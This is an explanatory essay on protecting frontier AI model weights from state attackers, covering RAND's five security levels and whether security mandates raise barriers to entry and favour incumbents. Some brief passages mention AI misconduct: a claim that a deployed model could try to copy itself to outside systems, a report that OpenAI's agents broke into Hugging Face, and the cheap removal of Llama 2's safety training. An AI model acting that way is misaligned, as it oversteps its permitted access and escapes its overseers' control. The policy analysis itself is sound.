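# High Security Requirements as Economies of Scale and Barriers to Entry in Frontier AI

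## What protection against state attackers means and why its cost matters for competition

Frontier AI security is the protection of the most capable AI models, and the computers that hold them, against theft, leaks and sabotage. Frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current capability, face the same criminals and careless employees as any other technology company. They also face foreign intelligence services, which have good reason to put a great deal of effort into attacking a leading model. Keeping out an intelligence service is much harder and more expensive than keeping out a criminal, and some of the cost is the same for small and very large developers. Security therefore affects competition, because its cost influences who can afford to build frontier models.

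### What a thief gains

Computers train a model by adjusting a vast set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored as a file, which is terabytes in size for a frontier model. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying to train it.

This file deserves more protection than anything else a developer owns, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, a non-profit American research organisation with long experience of defence questions. The weights combine everything expensive about a model: the computing power, the training data and the improvements in method. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio,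 Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. RAND put it at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Beyond the weights, a thief needs only chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that engineers fix before training starts. An engineer could memorise the architecture, and a thief might also infer it from the weights.

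RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the techniques and know-how behind a model are spread across source code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. A state that stole only the weights would therefore have the current model but would still have to work out how to train the next one.

A state also has reasons to steal a model's weights beyond saving the cost of training. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how customers use them, but a state that steals the weights can avoid both controls. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, described how his group at the non-profit Palisade Research removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, gave a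 reason for attacks that would apply even if a rival state had caught up. Once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, a country could lose its lead after a short interruption, so rivals would have a growing incentive to sabotage each other's models. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who work on defences against state attackers.

States have stolen comparable things before. Ladish's examples include design data for the F-35 fighter, which Chinese hackers reached through less secure contractors, and 22 million US government personnel records. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of AI model weights as of December 2025, although RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly. The absence of known thefts is weak evidence of safety, because many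 of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed just over 30 people, including government security officials and senior staff at frontier AI companies. They listed 38 ways to get at model weights, such as guessing passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins, and asked which kinds of attacker could carry out each. They used the answers to build a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker it is meant to stop, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

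| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; use of a commercial cloud provider's data centres |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort or looking for easy targets | Storing weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying; a programme to detect disloyal staff |
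| SL4 | Standard operations of the leading state services, which can run more than 100 of them a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use; eight independent layers of defence |

An insider here is anyone with legitimate access to the systems that hold the weights. Thiergart argues that developers must now count their own AI models as insiders, since a model that works inside the company could try to copy itself to outside systems.

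The first two levels are mostly good ordinary practice, and a company gets many of the SL1 protections by renting from a modern cloud provider. SL3 focuses on shrinking the attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker could try to get in. SL4 is a bigger change. State services stockpile software flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, so at the critical points RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware. Safeguards there have to be built into specialised hardware, which may mean setting up data centres differently, and productivity and convenience suffer much more than at SL3.

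SL4 and SL5 both concern attacks by states, but they differ in how badly the state wants the model. Ladish gives the example of a company that China would like to hack but ranks 400th on its list of priorities. SL4 might be enough for that company, but not for one at the top of the list. Only SL5 amounts to fully state-proof security, and RAND is cautious even about that. It says a system at the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

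### Whether anyone can reach the upper levels

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would keep out even the most capable states, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Much of the experts' disagreement comes from a shortage of public evidence. Their opinions differed little on ordinary hacking but a great deal on methods that few attackers use and few academics study, such as reading data from the signals that hardware gives off, or using a large stock of unknown software flaws. They also disagreed about the measures that would most disrupt daily work. Some insisted that a developer must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary,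 infeasible or unjustified. They were similarly divided on capping the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. They agreed overwhelmingly on the value of confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a chip processes it, though the technology was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible". Reaching it would take further research and probably help from the national security agencies. Ladish was somewhat more hopeful. He thought the problem needed no new fundamental science, but he took seriously RAND's suggestion that the research might take five years. Thiergart's task force wants American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years of her 2025 talk, though she left open whether a developer could keep serving users at that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the first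 revision of a written standard, describes SL5 in the same cautious terms as RAND. It clarifies what SL5 would require but doesn't show that any developer can achieve it.

The dispute also matters for competition, because security costs can give large developers a substantial advantage over small ones only if the upper levels are attainable but very expensive. If SL3 is enough, the extra cost of stopping states is small, and so is any advantage of being large. If nothing is enough, a rule requiring SL5 would shut out every developer, rich or poor.

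### Where leading developers stand

Outsiders' estimates of AI developers' security have risen slightly. In February 2024 Ladish, who had earlier worked on security at the AI company Anthropic, guessed that most developers were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart thought most were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on protecting models that companies use internally, puts the frontier companies broadly at SL3. None of these estimates comes with a method that a reader could check, but they all suggest that the leading companies may be able to stop criminals and cannot count on stopping a determined state. Bengio and colleagues say only that security varies across the industry, with some developers committing to protect weights against crime syndicates and insiders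 and others making no public commitment.

The companies' own statements are more detailed, but outsiders cannot easily verify them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced stronger protection of weights, under the company's own scale of safety levels, starting with the release of Claude Opus 4. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets the goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but adds that the company cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company expects that it may one day be a target of the world's best-resourced attackers. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks, a central part of SL5, would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it reported a prototype of its main workflows under extreme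 security, built largely to find out how much such conditions would reduce productivity, without a focus on the corresponding physical security. By these accounts, Anthropic is preparing for the upper levels but has not reached them.

Several lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026, listed in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, give some reason for caution about such statements. In April an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview, a model on limited release, through a contractor's access. In March a misconfigured system had revealed information about the same model early, and the source code of a company product had leaked by accident. Nobody is reported to have copied weights in any of these cases, and using a model is different from possessing it. The essay also credits Anthropic with a few measures close to SL4, such as limits on outgoing data, though the company enforces these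 in the network and SL4 requires enforcement in hardware.

Other developers have mostly published intentions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed weight security among their shared components. These commitments are sometimes conditional. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that recommends security level 4 for models able to automate AI research, on the understanding that the whole field must adopt it. For models that would greatly help a cyberattacker, the same framework recommends only level 2, partly on the grounds that the "costs to innovation" of anything higher are unwarranted.

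That reluctance is as much commercial as technical. Ladish thought companies' existing incentives might get them to SL3 and in some cases SL4, but not to SL5. He guessed that SL5 could take about a third of an AI company's budget and would put any company that paid for it at a disadvantage if its competitors did not. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, likewise call for public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers and governments, and they disclose that the firm could profit from their recommendations.

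### Fixed costs, scale and entry

How such a cost affects competition depends on how it changes with the size of the firm, and a bakery is enough to show this. Suppose a town requires every bakery to maintain a fire-suppression system that costs $20,000 a year, however much bread it sells. That is a fixed cost. Flour is a scale-dependent cost, because twice as many loaves need twice as much of it. If *F* is the fixed cost, *q* the number of loaves and *v* the flour and labour in each, then

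cost per loaf = *F*/*q* + *v*.

If a village bakery and a bread factory each spend $20,000 a year on fire safety, the bakery pays a dollar per loaf on sales of 20,000 loaves, and the factory pays one cent per loaf on sales of two million. Economists call this fall in cost per unit an economy of scale. The reverse, a diseconomy of scale, can occur if the factory spreads over thirty sites and has to post a watchman at each, then hire managers to check on the watchmen. These added costs may rise with output until the factory pays more per loaf than the bakery.

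The fire rule is a barrier to entry if it makes it harder for a new bakery to compete with existing ones. It may also raise market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of the market, if newcomers stay away or small bakeries close. But a barrier does not always raise concentration. The fire rule would not raise it in a town where nobody else could have afforded the ovens anyway.

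Securing frontier AI involves both fixed costs and costs that grow with the number of sites. Even a developer with a single data centre needs security staff on call day and night, while each additional site needs its own guards and hardware checks. Attackers also have economies of scale. RAND noted that once a state has paid to develop hacking tools, it can reuse them, so each further attack costs far less than the first. A small developer with a valuable model therefore cannot assume that it is too small to be worth attacking.

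The open questions are whether the cost of state-proof security favours the largest AI and cloud companies, and what governments should do if it does. Governments could impose a security mandate, which is a legal duty to meet a stated standard. They could go further and adopt an eligibility test, which would let a developer train or hold a frontier model only if it met the standard. There are three competing positions. The first is that security mandates would entrench the incumbents, the developers already at the frontier, because entrants have less business over which to spread the cost. The second is that a developer who cannot protect a frontier model from states should not train one, even if that leaves fewer competitors. The third is that the price of compute, the chips and power used for training, already determines who can compete, and security adds too little to that price to matter.

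## The view that security mandates protect incumbents

Someone can accept that foreign states will try to steal AI models and still oppose a law requiring developers to stop them. Critics fear that such laws would entrench incumbents, and some researchers working to strengthen AI security share this fear. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), a RAND report on how to raise security standards at AI companies, warns that overly stringent standards "may favor well-resourced companies" and make it harder for smaller ones to enter the market.

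Mitch and colleagues compared four approaches, ranging from voluntary cooperation to legal standards that the government would enforce on every developer of high-risk models. They thought enforced standards were the most likely to defend against states, but would also burden the industry most. The concern about competition is therefore strongest for the kind of rule that defending against states would probably require. Mitch and colleagues added that strict rules could slow even rich developers and help foreign competitors that may not face similar ones. If a mandate can hurt incumbents too, critics have to explain how incumbents could still benefit overall.

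### How a rule can help a company that has to pay for it

The view rests partly on the fact that a fixed cost adds less to the cost of each unit for a large producer than for a small one. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative American news site, applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can easily afford and a startup cannot. Product liability, the duty to compensate people whom a product harms, instead grows with what the product does, so a developer with many customers would rather face audits. A security mandate works like an audit to the extent that its cost is fixed. Small suppliers to the US Defense Department have made a similar complaint about the department's cybersecurity rules.

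But a lower cost per unit doesn't explain why an incumbent would want the rule, since it still has to pay. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a possible motive in 1983, which they called raising rivals' costs. A firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure hurts its rivals so much more that they shrink or leave the market.

Suppose the bread factory makes 20 cents on each loaf before it pays the $20,000 for fire safety. Ten village bakeries, each selling 20,000 loaves a year, cannot afford the rule and close, and all their customers go to the factory. The factory sells 200,000 more loaves, earns an extra $40,000 and ends the year $20,000 better off than it was without the rule. If *m* is the profit on each loaf before the fixed cost *F*, and Δ*q* is the number of extra loaves sold, the factory gains whenever

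*m* × Δ*q* > *F*.

It gains even more if weaker competition lets it raise its price. But if only three bakeries close, it earns an extra $12,000 and still loses $8,000 overall. An incumbent therefore benefits from a costly rule only if it has rivals that the rule would weaken.

Critics think the leading AI companies have such rivals in the developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe says that OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats". The article cites Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were just over four months behind the best closed American ones. A duty to keep weights secret would prohibit these rivals from publishing theirs.

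The rest of the argument is about who writes the rule. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. A few firms with a lot at stake will organise to influence a rule, while millions of people who each lose a little will not. Economists and political scientists use the term regulatory capture when an agency ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. Townhall gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years.

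Regulatory capture can happen without bribery, because a regulator needs people who understand the subject, and in a young field most of them work for the companies or close to them. Few people know how to protect a frontier data centre against a foreign intelligence service, and the task force that wrote the draft SL5 standard drew its members from across the industry. The leading companies may gain still more influence. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the proposal.

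It is less clear that such a body would set a standard too expensive for entrants. Mitch and colleagues expected an industry-led certification scheme to have more lenient security requirements, because strict ones would discourage companies from joining. A captured standard might therefore be too weak to stop spies but one that startups could afford, so it would have little effect on competition.

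Critics can make their case without accusing anyone of lying about the danger. In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, described laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws out of sincere moral conviction, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, profited because their legal competitors had to close. In the dispute over AI, the Baptists are people who fear catastrophic misuse, and the bootleggers are companies that would gain from the rules. Critics often accuse Anthropic of being both. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, goes further, arguing that the industry doesn't need to capture the rules because it created them.

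### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The best measurements of a strict rule shifting business towards large firms come from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how organisations collect and share personal data. Regulators could enforce it from 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied its effect on web technology vendors, which supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics.

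When someone opens a web page, the browser also contacts the vendors that the site uses, so an outsider can identify them. The researchers took the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. After removing duplicates and sites that never loaded, they had just over 27,000. They visited each home page as if from France, once just before the deadline and 13 more times up to December 2018, and recorded the vendors.

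They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. They defined a vendor's share as its percentage of all links between sites and vendors.

| | Before the deadline | One week after | End of 2018, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
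| Average vendors per site | 14.5 | 12.4 | Back to the starting level |
| Concentration, all vendors | 146 | 171 | Back to the starting level |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | 348 | 436 | 6.3% higher |

Websites cut the number of vendors they used by about 15% within a week, and mostly kept the big ones. When a site had used Google's advertising platform alongside a competitor and dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. Google and Facebook account for the whole increase in concentration, and concentration among the other vendors fell slightly.

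The study's main weakness is that it has no control group. Sites outside Europe also had to comply if they served Europeans, so the researchers could only compare the same sites before and after the deadline. They trust the first week's change most, because it was sudden and other trends had little time to affect it. Concentration returned to normal by December, which is harder to interpret. The increase may have been temporary regardless of enforcement, or it may have faded because regulators imposed no fines on this industry until the end of 2020. The increase lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, which gives some support to the second explanation. If that explanation is right, a security mandate with regular inspections could raise concentration for longer.

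The GDPR evidence also differs from the bakery story in how the large firms gained. Johnson and colleagues measured which vendors websites chose, not what the vendors spent on compliance. They suggest that websites may have preferred large vendors because these had better products or seemed legally safer. Something similar could happen in AI if a bank or ministry, faced with strict security rules, chose the developer with the best-known name. But the vendor market had well over a hundred firms in advertising alone, and a website could drop one in a day. The study therefore makes it plausible that a strict rule would favour large AI developers, but it doesn't show how big the effect would be in a market with only a few leading companies.

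### Accusations of capture since 2025

The companies have not always asked for regulation. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (March 2025) reported that the top AI companies had moved from begging for rules to promoting policies for growth and beating China. Anthropic remained more supportive of regulation, and in September 2025 endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to publish how they manage serious risks.

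A month later David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

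Meanwhile, OpenAI's leaders were helping to fight some of the new rules. The company's president, Greg Brockman, was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigned against the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law, as Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported. Then, on 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements. Its statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), asked Congress for common testing, independent assessments, incident reporting and stronger cybersecurity protections. It also endorsed four California bills, which covered AI risk assessment, standards for AI auditors, protection of young people and screening of synthetic gene orders. OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of these bills, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most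 Powerful AI Models*. The company said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. Two months before the statement, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

Lehane anticipated the objection that security requirements would entrench incumbents. He wrote that the requirements should apply to a few well-resourced laboratories and not to startups, and that they should not become a way to restrict open models. He also argued that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, because the leading laboratories currently set most of the rules for themselves.

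When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the leading companies to slow down, with regulation that covered all of them, David Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI were a duopoly and could slow down without anyone's permission. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that if they insisted on their preferred regulation first, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall's *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance told companies that feared their own inventions to stop building them and to give others the tools to defend themselves. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicted that only "deep-pocketed and established players" would be able to meet the new burdens.

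Other critics expect the companies to get rules that are too light. A Los Angeles Times column, *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), complained that the industry wants regulation only if it has designed it, and cited a call by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a "lighter touch". Both groups of critics are suspicious of the companies' motives, but they predict different rules, and only a heavy rule would keep out small competitors.

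Most of this dispute is about audits, outside evaluators and government approval of models, and little of it is about protecting weights from theft. Leicht's *Locked Down* comes closer to addressing security. Leicht thinks the dangers to national security are real and that governments will inevitably take more control of frontier AI. He fears their controls will concentrate power in ways that are hard to reverse, and he wants security measures that also distribute some of that power.

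### Incumbents' support as evidence

The critics often treat a company's support for a rule as evidence that the rule protects the company. How strong this evidence is depends on whether the company would also have supported a rule that was simply sound. In terms of probability,

odds after seeing the support = odds before × (chance of support if the rule is protectionist ÷ chance of support if it is sound).

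A company's support for a security rule is weak evidence that the rule is protectionist if the company would also be likely to support a sound one. Suppose a critic starts out thinking that a rule is equally likely to be protectionist or sound. If the company would support a protectionist rule 80% of the time and a sound one 60% of the time, its support raises the probability of protectionism from 50% to only 57%. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out rules that are both sound and protectionist.

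There is good reason to expect incumbents to support a sound security mandate. A developer that pays for security its competitors skip is at a disadvantage, as Mitch and colleagues also note. One that wanted to protect its model would therefore ask for a rule that bound everyone, as would one that wanted to burden its rivals.

The companies' past behaviour is somewhat more informative. OpenAI's leaders probably would not have spent money to defeat a sponsor of safety rules if they had long seen such rules as a way to keep out competitors. A critic could answer that protection became more valuable as cheap open models caught up, which would also explain the change of position in 2026. But the companies' security policies don't look like an attempt to price out rivals either. A company that wanted to use security as a barrier would have reason to push for the most expensive levels, yet one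 developer's framework calls for only level 2 for models that would greatly help a cyberattacker.

Support for security rules is better evidence that the danger is real when it comes from people with no market share to protect. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that has criticised OpenAI, was pleasantly surprised when the company endorsed mandatory audits in Illinois. Persuasion's *We Need An AI Regulator* attributes Washington's turn towards regulation in 2026 to national security officials, who were alarmed by what the latest models could do to government computers. Critics of the rules have interests too, since a venture capitalist may own shares in startups that would have to pay to comply.

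None of this settles whether a particular rule would harm competition. Goble (2026), in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, sensibly suggests asking who could afford to comply, since a real danger and a commercial advantage can exist together. The exemption for small developers that OpenAI proposes would help a startup that never comes near the frontier. A startup that approached the frontier would eventually lose the exemption and face the full cost, perhaps before it had the revenue to pay. The exemption therefore removes much of the burden on small companies in general, but much less for the few that might challenge the incumbents.

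Replacing the mandate with liability, as some critics prefer, would avoid that sudden cost but do less to prevent theft. Someone harmed by a stolen model might never find out where it came from, and a small developer could go bankrupt long before paying for the damage from a catastrophe. The critics' case is strongest when a mandate imposes a large, mostly fixed cost all at once, just as a promising competitor is about to reach the frontier.

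## The view that only developers who can protect a model should train it

Some people would accept a security rule even if it stopped a promising competitor just short of the frontier, because they think that a developer unable to protect a model from states should not train it. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Someone who steals a frontier model could do great harm with it.
2. Most of the harm would fall on people outside the company that trained the model, so the company spends too little on preventing theft.
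3. A company that cannot prevent theft is in effect training the model for the thief as well as for itself.
4. Such a company therefore has a strong reason not to train the model, and governments have a reason to stop it.

The writers closest to this view differ on how far to take it. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) compares AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories, and wants the government to control the riskiest models accordingly. Nevo, who worked on RAND's report on model weights, is more cautious in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, and wants the US government to develop the means of reaching SL5 within two to three years and decide later whether to require their use, reward it or leave it voluntary. Anthropic came closest to acting on this view when it promised in 2023 to stop training if its own safeguards fell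 short, but it withdrew the promise in 2026.

### The harm a thief could do

A state that wants to lead in AI gains little from stealing a model that has been on sale for months. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, therefore expect thieves to target models that a company still uses only internally. These are the first models to acquire new skills in cyberattack or weapon design, and some help with research for the next generation. Delaney and Acharya fear that if China stole a model able to automate research, it could overtake the United States, because China has more energy infrastructure and is willing to build on a large scale. If they are right, a rule that took effect only when a company released a model would come too late to prevent such thefts.

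A model may also become more dangerous after it is stolen. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on whether to pause AI development, points out that people could keep improving leaked weights through post-training, the additional training after the main run. A developer that judged its model safe to lose could turn out to be wrong a year later, with no way to get the weights back.

This argument doesn't apply to a model that does nothing new, because a thief gains little by stealing what anyone can download. Arnold would leave low-risk models unregulated and require government-audited data centres and security clearances only for models that cross thresholds such as the ability to plan strategically and make decisions without people.

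### Why developers spend too little

A baker deciding whether to install a fire-suppression system thinks about losing the bakery. The baker has less reason to think about the houses next door, although a fire could destroy them too. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders in this way an externality. Suppose a security measure costs *C* and lowers the probability of theft by *d*. If a theft would cost the developer *L* and everyone else *E*, the measure is worth buying

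for the developer if *d* × *L* > *C*,

for society if *d* × (*L* + *E*) > *C*.

In a hypothetical example, a security measure costs $100 million and cuts the chance of theft by five percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, the measure saves the developer only $50 million on average, so the developer doesn't buy it. But if the theft would also do $20 billion of harm to others, the measure is worth more than $1 billion to society.

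Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in a company's AI system for use in wartime. The flaw would not hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to look for it. Some security work also helps competitors. Delaney and Acharya mention fixing bugs in free software that the whole industry uses, work that each company would rather leave to the others.

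Opponents of regulation answer that no company wants to lose its most valuable asset. That is true, and it probably explains why developers defend themselves fairly well against criminals and commercial rivals. The argument is less convincing for state attacks, because an intelligence service that steals a model for its own use may never compete for the developer's customers. The theft could therefore do enormous harm while costing the developer little revenue.

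The companies' published plans are consistent with underinvestment. Nevo observed in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. A company may do more than it promises, so these plans are only indirect evidence of spending.

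### Training for the thief

The claim that an insecure developer is training for the thief needs some qualification, because a theft is a risk and not a certainty. If a model would bring the public benefits *B*, and a theft with probability *p* would do harm *H*, training is worthwhile when

*B* > *p* × *H*.

If a model would bring the public $50 billion in benefits and its theft would cause $500 billion in harm, it would be worth training as long as the chance of theft stayed below 10%. A developer's inability to rule out theft is therefore a reason not to train a model, but other reasons can outweigh it. It becomes decisive if the harm would be catastrophic or theft is very likely.

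*H* should include only the harm that the thief could not have done without stealing the model. A startup two years behind the leaders adds almost nothing to *H*, because spies would rather steal a better model, but one that has nearly caught up gives them another place to steal a leading model from. The argument is therefore strongest against the few entrants that might challenge the incumbents.

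Taken literally, this view also applies to the incumbents, since none of them is known to have reached SL5. Anyone unwilling to stop all frontier training has to accept some risk of theft. To justify excluding only the entrants, they then need evidence that the incumbents' risk is much lower.

### Why holders want a binding rule

A developer that pays for strong security when its competitors don't is at a disadvantage, which can stop every developer from paying, even those that would like better protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each earn $10 billion a year and strong security costs $1 billion. If only one pays, it also works more slowly and loses $2 billion of business to the other. A developer without strong security loses an average of $1.5 billion a year to theft. The table gives one developer's yearly profit in billions of dollars.

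| | Its rival pays for security | Its rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| It pays for security | 9 | 7 |
| It does not | 10.5 | 8.5 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer earns $1.5 billion more by not paying. The rival is in the same position, so neither pays, and each ends up with $8.5 billion instead of the $9 billion it would have had if both had paid. This is a race to the bottom even without counting any harm to outsiders. A rule that made both pay would leave both better off.

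The loss of speed may matter more than the financial cost of security. Delaney and Acharya expect isolated networks to slow development and put off talented staff used to Silicon Valley's open culture. They also think a company cannot wait for a breach before investing in security, because good security takes a long time to build.

A country can tolerate a slowdown that a single company cannot. If security measures slowed every American developer by 10%, their ranking would stay the same and their models would be less likely to be stolen. The weakness of this argument, which Mitch and colleagues raised, is that strict rules could help foreign competitors. *We're Not Ready* raises the same problem with pauses, which could drive researchers to countries without one.

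### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is for a company to bind itself. Its scaling policy, first published in 2023, was a voluntary plan to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more capable. The company described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, which was in effect an eligibility test for itself.

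Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It now lists security at about RAND's SL4 for the most dangerous models only as a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

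Anthropic (2026) explained the change by saying that it had managed its existing protections alone and at reasonable cost, but that higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It kept the existing protections and promised to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has either a clear lead or strong evidence that all its closest competitors have contained the risk of catastrophe.

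In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real. They also show that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because an escape clause let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors had not adopted similar ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes a similar point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, though he concedes that readers could easily have taken the promise as binding. Anthropic used to begin with strict standards that it could lower if competitors lagged, whereas it now begins with looser ones and raises them if competitors do the same or if it is clearly ahead.

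The change supports the case for a binding rule, because a company unusually vocal about AI risk concluded that it could not, on its own, promise to pay for the highest security. This evidence is not conclusive, since a company that simply found its promise too expensive would have given the same explanation. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have made more unilateral commitments, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals, and that its reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for regulation.

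The old policy also had two weaknesses that a public rule might share. The company had a reason not to find a model dangerous, because that finding would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. A legal eligibility test would give every developer the same reason to understate what its models can do. The second weakness is that a company that sets its own test can change it. In May 2025, the same month it activated its current protections, Anthropic stopped requiring them to withstand sophisticated insiders. It explained that the dangers in question came mainly from large numbers of users getting around safeguards, and hardly at all from the few employees who might be able to steal a model.

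### Whether fewer developers means fewer thefts

A strict rule would leave fewer companies holding frontier models, and its supporters count this as a benefit. One successful theft is enough to put a model in a hostile state's hands, so what matters is the chance that at least one developer fails. If each of *n* developers has the same probability *p* of losing its model over some period, and the thefts are independent of one another, that chance is

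1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

These illustrative figures show how much depends on *p*:

| Developers | Chance of theft from each | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 3 | 10% | 27% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% |
| 3 | 30% | 66% |

Going from ten developers to three cuts the risk by more than half if nothing else changes, and by more if the three spend their extra revenue on better security. But if attackers concentrate on the three remaining developers and the chance of theft from each rises to 30%, the risk is no lower than it was with ten.

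*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, gives reasons to expect both effects. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on each. It would also be a more tempting target, and states might attack it sooner, before its defences were ready. Forethought thinks that merging projects would probably do more to keep models from weaker thieves than from China, which has great resources and would try harder. This is a problem for a rule meant mainly to stop the most capable states.

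Independence is also a strong assumption. Developers often use the same chips, software and cloud providers, so one flaw can expose several at once. In the extreme case, if every theft depended on a single shared flaw with a 10% chance of discovery, the overall risk would be 10% whether there were three developers or ten.

Developers also differ in how secure they are. Suppose nine have a 5% chance of losing their model and one has a 40% chance. The chance of at least one theft is 62%. If only the least secure developer stops training, it falls to 37%, whatever that developer's size, and the other nine go on competing.

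### Concentrated power

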